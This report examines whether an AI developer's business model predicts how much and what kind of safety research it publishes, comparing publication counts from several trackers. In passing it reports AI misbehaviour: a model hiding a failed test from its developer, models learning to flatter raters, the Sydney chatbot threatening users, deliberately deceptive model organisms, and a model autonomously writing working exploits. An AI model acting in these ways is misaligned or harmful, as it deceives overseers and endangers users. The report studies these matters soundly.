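# Does an AI developer's business model predict what safety research it publishes?

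## What are the four business models, and what counts as safety research?

AI developers are companies that train large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some also employ researchers who study how those models could go wrong or do harm, and who publish part of what they find. The number of publications varies widely. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a ranking of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It lists 46 technical safety publications by Anthropic, the American maker of Claude, up to the end of May 2026, and none by Mistral, the best-known French developer.

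The two companies also make money differently. Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't release them. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models and earns money from related services, such as hosted versions and contracts with businesses. This difference may help explain the gap, but the companies also differ in size, country and their founders' goals. The question is whether an AI developer's business model predicts how much safety research it publishes, and what kind.

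### Four ways to earn

In this report, a company's business model is the way it earns, or plans to earn, most of its revenue. The main developers fall roughly into four classes.

| Class | How it earns | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-centric firm | Renting out computing and hosted software, including other developers' models | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Frontier-model firm | Selling access to its own most capable models | OpenAI, Anthropic |
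| Conglomerate | Many businesses, which largely pay for the AI laboratory | Alphabet (Google DeepMind), SpaceX (xAI) |
| Open-weights firm | Trade around models that anyone can download and run | Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba (Qwen), Meta in its Llama years |

The frontier-model firms fit their category most easily. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, lists three products from an earlier version of that filing: a platform on which other companies build their own tools, an agent that writes code and an agent that does office work. All three are forms of Claude. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion for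 the first time in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Microsoft fits the cloud class well. Cloud services, including hosted office software, brought in about 60% of its revenue in the year to June 2025. Amazon is a looser fit because most of its sales are still retail. Its cloud unit accounted for under a fifth of sales in 2025 but more than half of operating profit, and Amazon sells most of its AI to other businesses through that unit.

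A conglomerate's AI laboratory does not have to cover its own costs. Advertising supplied nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, and that money supports Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI, built its business on rocket launches and satellite internet.

Developers in the open-weights class release their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, often without paying the developer, so the developer needs other sources of income. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai sell hosted access to their models and do work for business customers. DeepSeek, also Chinese, was funded by the hedge fund it grew out of.

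### Where the classes run together

The frontier-model firms' revenue figures are hard to compare because the firms count cloud sales differently. Dina (2026) points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Anthropic includes the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference exists because companies with different business models trade with one another. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic and also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so one customer's payment can support both a cloud business and a model business.

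Some infrastructure contracts are large enough to blur the classification of business models. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven in Anthropic's filing, worth $630 billion together, with partners that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, puts the reported price of Anthropic's computing contract with xAI at $1.25 billion a month. At that price, xAI would receive $15 billion a year for renting out computers, which would ordinarily be called a cloud business, although the rest of the company looks like a conglomerate.

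Alphabet fits three of the four business models. It sells advertising, it runs one of the largest cloud businesses, which brought in about a seventh of its revenue in 2025, and it sells access to its own frontier model, Gemini. Without the advertising, it would resemble a combination of Amazon's cloud unit and OpenAI.

Alibaba and Meta are harder to classify. Alibaba earns most of its revenue from online shopping, has a substantial cloud unit, and gives away the weights of its Qwen models. Meta earns almost everything from advertising, and released the weights of its Llama models for years before its leadership grew more cautious about doing so. Both would be conglomerates if classified by revenue alone, but they are in the open-weights class because of how they chose to release their models.

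Meta and Alibaba could reasonably be classed as conglomerates instead of open-weights firms, and any conclusion about what open-weights firms publish depends on that choice. The Future of Life Institute counts a small number of safety publications from the open-weights class, all of them from these two companies, so moving both would leave the class with none.

A developer's customers and its decision to release model weights can be classified separately. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices, does this. Four of the companies sell to businesses, two to consumers and seven to both. Five publish their weights and eight do not. The four that sell to businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. The open-weight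 developers scored higher on average than the closed ones, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half.

Those scores measure disclosure in general, not safety research, but they suggest that the answer can depend on how one sorts the companies. One company can also greatly shift an average over four or five. IBM scored 95, when the mean for all 13 companies was 41. The four-way scheme is less tidy than two separate sorts, but its classes roughly match how these companies compete. The borderline cases need care throughout.

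### What counts as safety research

Alignment research is work on making a model do what its developer and users intend. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), for example, Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposes treating alignment as an engineering problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the approach relies on continuous testing and several overlapping safety mechanisms, so that one may catch a fault that another misses.

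Misuse research is work on detecting or preventing people's harmful use of a model. The problem is the user rather than the model, which may be doing exactly what its user intends when it helps someone write a computer virus. A model that hides a failed test from its developer, by contrast, has an alignment problem. OpenAI's regular reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the company's strengths, count as misuse research. Some publications cover both subjects, such as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as the four ways very capable AI could cause severe harm and addresses the first two.

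Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The ambitious version aims to reverse-engineer the whole network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team was giving up that aim for a more modest one. The team would instead pick a task that stands in for a real safety problem and see whether looking inside the model helps. According to the Future of Life Institute, the team's examples of progress included uncovering a model's secret goals or knowledge, even though the researchers still understood the model very incompletely.

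Evaluation research measures a model's dangerous abilities or tendencies. In 2026, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model. It found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some runs for under $50. The same results might also attract customers who want to find flaws in their own software.

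That double reading is common, and it causes the most trouble with training from human feedback. In the usual version, people compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict how much a person would like a given answer, then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers interested in alignment did much of the early work on this method because it offered a way to teach a model a goal that nobody knows how to write down as a formula.

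It also made models far more pleasant to use. When OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 model in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT came out the same year. The work was plainly both safety research and product development, and asking which one the company "really" had in mind isn't useful. According to Rijo's report on Anthropic's filing, the company thinks businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty.

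The two aims can still conflict. People sometimes prefer flattery to correction, and a model trained on their choices can learn to flatter. Research on this fault may make a product less agreeable in the short run. Alignment work therefore does not consistently help or hurt sales.

Anyone who counts safety publications has to decide which work qualifies. The Future of Life Institute counts work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. It excludes research aimed at capability, papers on hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and the model cards that companies issue with a release. Excluding hallucination papers is defensible, since every vendor has a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations. But a model's honesty is also an alignment matter, so someone else could reasonably include them.

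### Done, published, achieved

A company's safety publication record consists of the safety papers, reports, tools and datasets it has made public. The record is not a reliable measure of how much safety work the company does or of how safe its models are.

A count of a company's publications can miss safety work. Z.ai has no publications in the Future of Life Institute's count, but it told the Institute in a survey that it has an unpublished internal strategy for extreme risks, and that it logs its staff's use of its models and analyses the logs for abnormal activity. This is the company's own account, and the strategy could be very thin. A company's count also excludes useful research by outsiders, who can study its models directly if it releases the weights.

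Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, Anthropic has the longest publication record and the highest overall grade, a C+. It got a D+ for preparedness against extreme risks. Some reviewers doubted that interpretability and similar methods would be enough, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Alibaba, with four publications, did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers had expected.

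The grades are not a clean measure of safety either, because reviewers based them partly on published research. To some extent, a company gets a better grade for publishing more. A direct measure would be something like the probability that a company's safeguards fail, but the Future of Life Institute found no company that had published a plan with such a number. Outsiders can count publications, which are evidence of effort, willingness to share, and what a company wants people to know about it, in proportions that probably vary between companies.

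### What it would mean to predict

A developer's business model predicts how many safety papers it publishes if knowing the business model makes guesses of that number more accurate across the whole set of companies. If you know nothing about a developer, a reasonable guess is the average for all developers. If you learn that it earns its money by selling its own models, you can guess the average for companies of that kind instead. If the typical error fell from 15 papers to 9, for example, knowing the business model would have removed 40% of the error.

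A fair test has to predict each company's safety research from that of the other companies in its class. The table has only eleven companies, and three of the four classes have two members each. In the frontier-model class, the prediction for OpenAI is based only on what Anthropic has published, and vice versa. A pattern in so little data can be real, but one unusual company can create or hide it.

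Prediction is also a weaker claim than causation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a stated public purpose (here, the responsible development of advanced AI) against its shareholders' financial interests. A company with that purpose might publish a great deal of safety research however it earned its money. If so, its business model could still help predict how much it publishes without being the cause.

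The same test applies to the mix of research, meaning the shares that go to alignment, interpretability, misuse and evaluation. A business model might help predict this mix even if it predicts little about how much a company publishes. But a company with no publications has no mix, so fewer companies can be included in this test than in the test of how much they publish.

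## Why would a company publish safety research, and what does each business model predict?

A company that publishes a research finding gives its competitors something it paid to discover. Economists have long studied why companies do this, mostly in industries such as drugs, biotechnology and chemicals. Their work isn't about AI safety, but most of the reasons they identify also apply to it, and these reasons suggest that different AI developers will publish different things.

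### What a company gains by publishing

Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022), in *Why do firms publish?*, reviewed 164 studies of companies that publish scientific papers. Access to outside knowledge comes up as a reason to publish in about 35% of the studies, attracting and keeping researchers in 34%, reputation in 27%, patent strategy in 21% and help with selling products in 17%. These percentages show how often scholars discuss each reason, not how much it matters to companies.

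Some of the clearest evidence is for recruitment as a reason to publish. Researchers build their reputations through publications, so many will accept less money from an employer that lets them publish. Rotolo and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Scott Stern, which found that among employers of biologists finishing a job search, the more science-minded ones paid less. In 2014, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that companies that restrict publishing are likely to pay extra, and to pay the most to researchers who think highly of their own ability or who trained at a top institution. These are presumably the researchers an AI laboratory most wants to hire. A safety researcher may also want to publish because a method for keeping AI under control does limited good if only one company has it.

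Publishing also gives a company access to what outsiders know, because academics are more willing to share data and early results with people who share theirs. A paper can lead universities to work on the company's problem at their own expense, which would help a developer that has found a fault in its model and doesn't know how to fix it.

Publishing research can improve a company's reputation, partly because acceptance by a good journal shows customers and investors that independent experts have checked the work. This effect is probably weaker for AI companies, which often post research on their own websites without independent review.

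A company can also publish research to spread its own technical standards. If other companies adopt its methods, its products will work with theirs and cost them less to adopt. If an AI developer's test for dangerous abilities becomes the standard one, the developer may not have to change much when a regulator starts to require testing.

Finally, a company can give away research to sell something else. Drug makers routinely publish papers that help persuade regulators and doctors, and earn their money from the drugs. In a sample of new drugs approved in the US between 1999 and 2004, the average drug came with about 19 publications and 23 patents. A cloud company could give away a security tool and earn money from the computing that customers rent once they feel safe enough to use AI.

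Patent strategy seems less important for safety research, but a company might publish a technique to stop others from patenting it. In 1994 the drug company Merck put human gene sequences in the public domain, which stopped others from patenting them and blocking its work. A company that hosts many developers' models could have the same interest in keeping a safety technique free for everyone.

### What it loses

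The best evidence on what a company loses by helping rivals comes from Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020). *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* covers 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. It treats citations of a company's scientific papers in its own patents as a sign that the company was using its research, and citations in competitors' patents as a sign that the research was helping rivals. It gives more weight to closer competitors.

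Companies published more when they used their own research and less when their rivals used it. But a field that becomes promising attracts more research and more citations from everyone at once, which could distort this comparison. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in tax credits between American states to estimate how much rivals would have patented for unrelated reasons. They found that each additional citation in a rival's patents was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation in the company's own patents with about 0.3 more. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and they acknowledge that others can benefit from research without citing it in a patent. AI companies probably do this often.

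Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto made several discoveries that Xerox failed to turn into products and that Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from. But the centre also developed the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business and earned enough to fund the centre for a time. What a company loses by publishing therefore depends on what it sells. A company that sells a chatbot may lose by publishing a method that makes it more reliable, because the method will often work on a competitor's chatbot too.

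Publishing can also create legal trouble. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault such as deception. If a company demonstrably knows how its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about records of how people use AI products. Detailed logs can reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and the paper suggests that companies keep them private as a rational response to lawsuits and competition.

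Part of the legal risk exists even if the company publishes nothing, because courts can demand internal documents. This gives companies a reason not to do the research at all, and counting publications can't distinguish a company that did the research but didn't publish it from one that never did it.

A detailed account of how a company blocks dangerous requests may help attackers get around the block. Delaney and colleagues also reasonably include the effort of writing a paper as a reason not to publish. A team may solve a problem, put the solution into the product and move on without writing it up.

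### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues also asked why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would do each kind of safety research, published or not. They considered three incentives: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. They left out the values of staff and founders because it was unclear which topics those values would favour, and because profit might matter more as the amounts of money involved grew.

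The strongest incentive for training from human feedback is usefulness, because people clearly prefer models trained this way. The training also makes a model less likely to offend users, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce content the law may forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. The incentive is much weaker for more speculative methods such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue to help a human judge questions that would be too hard to judge alone. Debate could matter a great deal for future models, but it does little for current products.

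Interpretability has less obvious commercial value. Most customers won't notice it, although good work impresses the technical people a company wants to hire. Understanding a model better may eventually help its developer build a more useful one. The prospect of regulation could encourage or discourage the research. A company that leads in interpretability would cope better with a law requiring AI decisions to be explainable, but its progress might make such a law more likely. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interest in the subject may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to general corporate incentives, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers they found.

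Robustness research tries to make models behave acceptably when they receive unusual or hostile inputs. In 2023, Microsoft learned that robustness matters for reputation when its new Bing chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users. Companies can also sell more robust models in markets such as surgery and driving, where regulators may demand strong proof of reliability. Robustness sometimes makes a model more cautious and lowers its best performance, but the tradeoff will often be worthwhile. Companies therefore have good reason to do this work, but they also have unusually good reason to keep it private, because publishing it could help attackers.

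Regulation matters most for evaluations. When Delaney and colleagues wrote, the European Union had just passed a law requiring evaluations of some general-purpose models, and an American executive order, since revoked, required developers of the most advanced models to share safety results with the government. A company might want to develop its own tests so that they fit how it works, or so that they look rigorous and are easy to pass. Evaluations can also help a company build products. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers often have to help it perform as well as possible, and they may learn how to make it more capable. The effect on the company's reputation depends on the result, since a failed test is bad publicity.

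These incentives better explain what research a company does than whether it publishes that research. A concern for reputation favours publishing, because a company gains little reputation from work nobody has heard of. But it can satisfy a regulator without publishing, and if research improves its product, it may prefer to keep that research from competitors.

### When does a paper pay?

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, treat publication as a bargain between a company and a scientist. The scientist wants money and recognition, and will accept a lower wage in return for permission to publish. The company worries that publication will help an imitator enter the market. In their model, if the company has no patent, disclosing an amount *d* leaves the two better off overall when:

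*b* × *d* > [*F*(*d*) − *F*(0)] × (*Π* − *π*)

Here *b* is what the scientist gains in recognition from each unit of disclosure, and *F*(*d*) is the probability that an imitator enters the market after the company discloses *d*. *Π* is the company's profit without an imitator, and *π* is its profit with one. The left side is the value of the recognition, which the company shares in by paying a lower wage. The right side is the added risk of an imitator multiplied by the profit the company would lose.

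An effective patent reduces the right side because it keeps imitators out even after they have read the paper. This helps explain why drug companies, which have strong patents, publish so much. Secrecy about other things might protect an AI company in the same way, since a rival may learn a great deal from a paper and still lack the computers or data to use it.

Gans and colleagues deliberately leave out some of the other benefits to the company. For safety research, it makes sense to add a term *G* for sales, goodwill and influence, and a term *L* for the costs of legal trouble, attacks and writing. The company should then publish when:

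*b* × *d* + *G* > [*F*(*d*) − *F*(0)] × (*Π* − *π*) + *L*

Suppose two companies independently develop the same filter, which halves the number of successful attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. One company rents out computing power for dozens of developers' models. The other sells its own model and markets it partly on safety. For either company, publishing the filter would make a rival ten percentage points more likely to copy it. These figures are invented.

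| | Cloud company | Model seller |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on wages and hiring | $1 million | $1 million |
| Extra sales and goodwill | $4 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss to imitators | 10% of $10 million = $1 million | 10% of $60 million = $6 million |
| Legal, security and writing costs | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net result of publishing | Gain of $3 million | Loss of $5 million |

A cloud company is likely to publish a safety filter that a model seller would keep to itself, mostly because the model seller has more profit at stake. If a rival copies the filter, the cloud company can still rent computing to the rival's customers, while the model seller loses one of its selling points.

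The model seller's decision could change without any change in its business. If publishing raised the chance of imitation by about 1.7 percentage points instead of ten, the company would break even. The increase might be that small once competitors had found similar filters on their own, so a company could reasonably withhold a method one year and publish it the next. The decision also depends on the paper's subject, since rivals would learn little that they could sell from a report on how criminals had tried to use the company's model.

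Nobody outside these companies knows the real figures, and the companies may not either. Someone with enough freedom to choose the numbers can use the inequality to explain any decision after the fact. It is useful only if it leads to predictions that could prove wrong.

### What each business model predicts

Some evidence suggests that employers influence what AI researchers study. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, identified 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers that each person wrote with the two employers. Company involvement made work on language processing more likely and work on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics less likely. Because the study compares papers by the same person, the difference can't be only due to companies hiring people with different interests. But the study covers AI research in general and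 doesn't show that companies with different business models steer researchers differently.

A cloud-centric firm earns money whichever model its customers choose, so it should want them to feel safe using any model. It should publish tools for security and privacy, and guardrails (filters and rules that limit what a model receives or does) that work with any vendor's model. It has less reason to study the inner workings of another company's models. Similarly, Strauss and colleagues suspect that Google DeepMind researches privacy and security because Google wants to sell AI through a secure cloud.

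A frontier-model firm depends on its model's reputation, has the most capable systems to test, is likely to attract regulators' attention early, and has logs of what its users do. These conditions favour evaluations and reports of misuse. Misuse reports are fairly safe to publish because the blame falls mainly on the users, but a study showing that the product harms ordinary customers is riskier. Consistent with this, Strauss and colleagues found that companies' risk disclosures concentrate on malicious users. Studies of these logs can also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues report that in early 2025, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations covered people using its own app but not businesses building on Claude.

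Alignment research is the hardest case to predict for frontier-model firms. They have the most use for it, so they should do a lot of it. But their closest rivals can use it too, which should make them reluctant to publish. Predicting that they will publish anyway assumes that the benefits to recruitment and trust outweigh the help to competitors. This is more plausible for a paper that describes a fault than for one that gives a full training recipe.

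At first, a conglomerate has little profit at stake in its models compared with its other businesses' earnings, so it can retain researchers by letting them publish on whatever interests them without risking much. As models become central to revenue, publishing could lose the company more money, so it should become more selective about what it publishes.

The theory is least clear about how much safety research open-weights firms would publish. They have already given away the model, so a paper may reveal little more. Gans and colleagues describe a similar effect with patents, where publishing knowledge that a patent has already disclosed costs a firm little extra. But an open-weights firm may also gain little from publishing, because it earns little from making other people's free copies safer.

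The mix of safety research is easier to predict. An open-weights firm can release a guard model, which screens another model's inputs or outputs, the same way it releases its main model, and business customers will want one. It also has reason to study tamper resistance, or ways to stop people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, because easy removal is a common argument for restricting open models. It is likely to publish few misuse reports because it can't see what people do with a model on their own machines. It may still publish some, since several of these firms also host their models and can see how people use the hosted versions.

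The predictions in the table are this report's own, and they were made after some of the publication records were already known, including Anthropic's long list and Mistral's empty one in the Future of Life Institute's count.

| Class | What it should publish | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-centric firm | Security, privacy and guardrail tools that work on any vendor's model | Most of its safety publications concern the alignment or inner workings of its own models, or its tools work only on those models |
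| Frontier-model firm | Alignment research, evaluations of dangerous abilities, and reports of misuse seen in its logs | It publishes little of one or more of these, or other classes give them a similar share of their safety publications |
| Conglomerate | Research on a broad range of safety topics until models become central to revenue | It publishes narrowly while model revenue is small, or just as broadly after models become central |
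| Open-weights firm | Guard models and work on tamper resistance, but few misuse reports | Most firms in the class release neither guard models nor tamper-resistance work, or misuse reports are as large a share as at frontier-model firms |

Alphabet could make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because it fits three of the four business models and almost anything it publishes would match one of the first three rows. The fair test is to judge it as a conglomerate, even when another row would fit its record better.

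## How are safety publications counted, and why do the counts disagree?

Checking these predictions requires a list of what each company has published. No official list exists, but several groups have compiled their own. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with four safety publications, while the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, credits it with 125. Both counts could be accurate, because the two organisations define safety research very differently.

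### Lists that people compiled by hand

The most selective counts cover only research on large-scale risks. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or to help people do large-scale harm. They read the companies' websites and wrote a program to search the titles in a public archive of preprints (papers that researchers post before formal review). A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or its first author worked at one of the companies.

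Delaney and colleagues then put each paper in the category that fit it best. Thirty-one (39%) were about improving human feedback, 19 (24%) about interpretability, 10 (13%) about robustness and 9 (11%) about evaluations. The other 11 covered smaller topics, such as honesty and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Only one paper was about model organisms of misalignment, and none was about limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do.

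These percentages are less precise than they look. Some papers fit several categories but count in only one, and reclassifying four of 80 papers changes a category's share by five percentage points. A title search also misses papers whose titles don't use the expected words. The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of a bug in the code, which Delaney and colleagues fixed in September 2024.

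The Future of Life Institute's list covers more companies and a later period. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, which ran to July 2025, for AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard of companies' safety practices. The Institute's staff extended the list to the end of May 2026 and added entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
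|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different company leads in each full year, and Anthropic's overall lead comes entirely from 2025. In the other years combined, it has 26 publications to Google DeepMind's 31. At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind led the list with 24 publications, followed by Anthropic with 18 and OpenAI with 14, and a reader might have concluded that a conglomerate publishes more than a frontier-model firm. The Institute's staff took over the list from Stein-Perlman in mid-2025, so some of the later changes could reflect different judgements about what belongs on it.

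The two lists do show similar publication rates. Delaney and colleagues found about 2.6 papers a month from the three companies together. The Institute lists 56 publications from the same companies in 2023 and 2024, or about 2.3 a month. For 2025, the Institute lists nine each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research, which surveys safety work across the field and includes blog posts, lists 14 and 13 respectively, but it describes these as a selection of each company's output rather than a full count.

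### Counts that software sorted

Broader definitions cover too many papers for a small team to read, so software does most of the sorting. Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and so on) that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found most of these by searching OpenAlex, an open research database, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including some that Delaney and colleagues had collected, so the two counts aren't fully independent.

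To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, including "risk", "testing" and "trust", which removed roughly half of the papers. They then asked a language model whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities', after an adjustment for joint authorship. A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026 with the same totals.

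One count defines safety broadly, covering the whole life of a product and including bias, privacy, security and public policy as well as alignment and interpretability. A paper on unfair hiring decisions could qualify under this definition, but it wouldn't belong on the Future of Life Institute's list.

ETO's definition is also broad. It covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real conditions, including work on bias, robustness and explainability. Staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO wrote simple rules for recognising safety research, kept those that were right at least 74% of the time on a test sample, and used them to label a much larger set. It then trained a classifier on these rough labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total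 at about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety.

This is the only one of these counts that includes both Microsoft and Amazon. The ten companies with the most safety articles between 2019 and 2024 were:

| Company | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
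| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | 124 | 70.5 |
| Bosch | 93 | 59.6 |
| Nvidia | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | 76 | 63.1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the top ten, so neither has more than 76 articles. Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools, has 93. This ranking makes sense if safety includes making a driver-assistance system reliable in the rain, but it is a poor guide to who is working on the alignment of advanced models.

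ETO's definition of safety research leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as work that uses AI to detect cyber intrusions. Both are close to the subjects that a cloud-centric firm is predicted to favour, so ETO may undercount this kind of research from Microsoft and Amazon. Strauss and colleagues have a category for privacy and security, but they don't cover Amazon.

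### What the searches missed

OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, one of the most prolific safety publishers, so Strauss and colleagues would have counted none if they hadn't also searched Anthropic's website. They didn't search Meta's website, and they acknowledge that their count probably understates corporate research as a result. They count only 64 generative AI papers of any kind from Meta, while ETO counts 124 safety articles. The two figures cover different years and use different rules for joint papers, but the gap is still suspicious.

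The extra search also made the counts uneven across companies. Strauss and colleagues treated every research post on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites as generative AI research, but a paper from Google or Microsoft had to be in OpenAlex and use one of the search terms. Short technical notes can therefore count for Anthropic and OpenAI when similar notes on another company's site do not.

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. But they noticed that OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback seemed to be missing from their data, which held only an earlier version with no citations recorded. The paper had about 13,000 citations at the time of their study, more than the 8,127 they credit to all of Anthropic's research. If they had included it as a safety paper,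 OpenAI would have led easily.

The same company name can cover different parts of a company in different counts. Strauss and colleagues use "Google DeepMind" for everything from Google, including parts that never belonged to DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues leave out Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. Someone comparing the two counts could mistake this difference for a change in how much Google DeepMind published.

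*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than six million peer-reviewed articles and found that industry did little research on responsible AI compared with its conventional AI research. A peer-reviewed sample like that is good for comparing whole industries, but it would leave out work that a company posts only on its own website, where Anthropic puts a lot of its research.

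The Future of Life Institute's list has no entry for Microsoft or Amazon. The closest substitute for Microsoft is the AI Lab Watch scorecard, which in July 2025 scored companies on boosting safety research. Anthropic got 68%, Google DeepMind 56%, OpenAI 37%, Meta 28%, Microsoft 15%, DeepSeek 8% and xAI 0%. Companies also get credit for mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models, so the scores aren't a count of papers. Stein-Perlman describes the scores on particular criteria as largely judgement calls. Still, Microsoft scores well behind the frontier-model firms on research about extreme risks, although it is near the top of ETO's table.

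### Who gets credit for a joint paper

AI companies write many papers with universities, and the counts divide the credit differently. ETO's *Documentation* credits an organisation with a whole article if at least one author lists it as an employer. An article by one Microsoft researcher and nine academics therefore counts as a full article for Microsoft. Strauss and colleagues use fractional authorship, so Microsoft would get a tenth of that article. Delaney and colleagues credit a company with the whole paper if its researcher is the first author. If its researcher is the fifth author, the company gets no credit unless the paper is also on its website.

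Fractional authorship reduces the number of corporate safety papers by a third, from 383 to 255, and the number of university safety papers by 45%, from 795 to 438. Universities then have 1.7 times as many safety papers as companies, down from 2.1 times. The adjustment favours institutions that write most of their papers alone, so a company that works with many academics will look more productive in ETO's count than in the one by Strauss and colleagues.

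Fractional authorship gives every author equal weight, although the first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done much more than the eighth. It also counts an author with two employers toward only one of them. Strauss and colleagues choose one of their 11 institutions where possible, so someone who works for Google and for a university outside the 11 would count entirely toward Google.

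### Volume or share?

A company with more researchers will usually publish more of everything, including safety research. One way to adjust for this is to measure safety papers as a share of all the company's papers, but the result then also depends on the total, which can be surprisingly hard to determine.

Strauss and colleagues give two different totals for the companies' generative AI research after adjusting for authorship, with 1,527 papers in one table and 1,272 in another. The difference of 255 equals the number of corporate safety papers, so the smaller total appears to leave out safety research, even though it is labeled "All Generative AI". The university totals of 3,578 and 3,140 differ in the same way. The 255 safety papers are 20% of the smaller corporate total and just under 17% of the larger one, which is close to the 16% that Strauss and colleagues report.

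The 16% average also doesn't represent a typical company, because Google accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers, or 63%. Microsoft has 369, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have between 62 and 64 each, so Anthropic could double its safety research without changing the average much.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, calculated each company's share of safety research from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a smooth curve to each company's share over time.

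Anthropic's safety share showed a clear downward trend, while OpenAI's was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. On the Future of Life Institute's list, however, Anthropic's publications rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. Both can be right. If a company went from 7 safety posts out of 10 to 20 out of 40 (invented totals), its safety output would nearly triple while its share fell from 70% to 50%. Finke similarly suggests that the people building products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may simply have started to post more.

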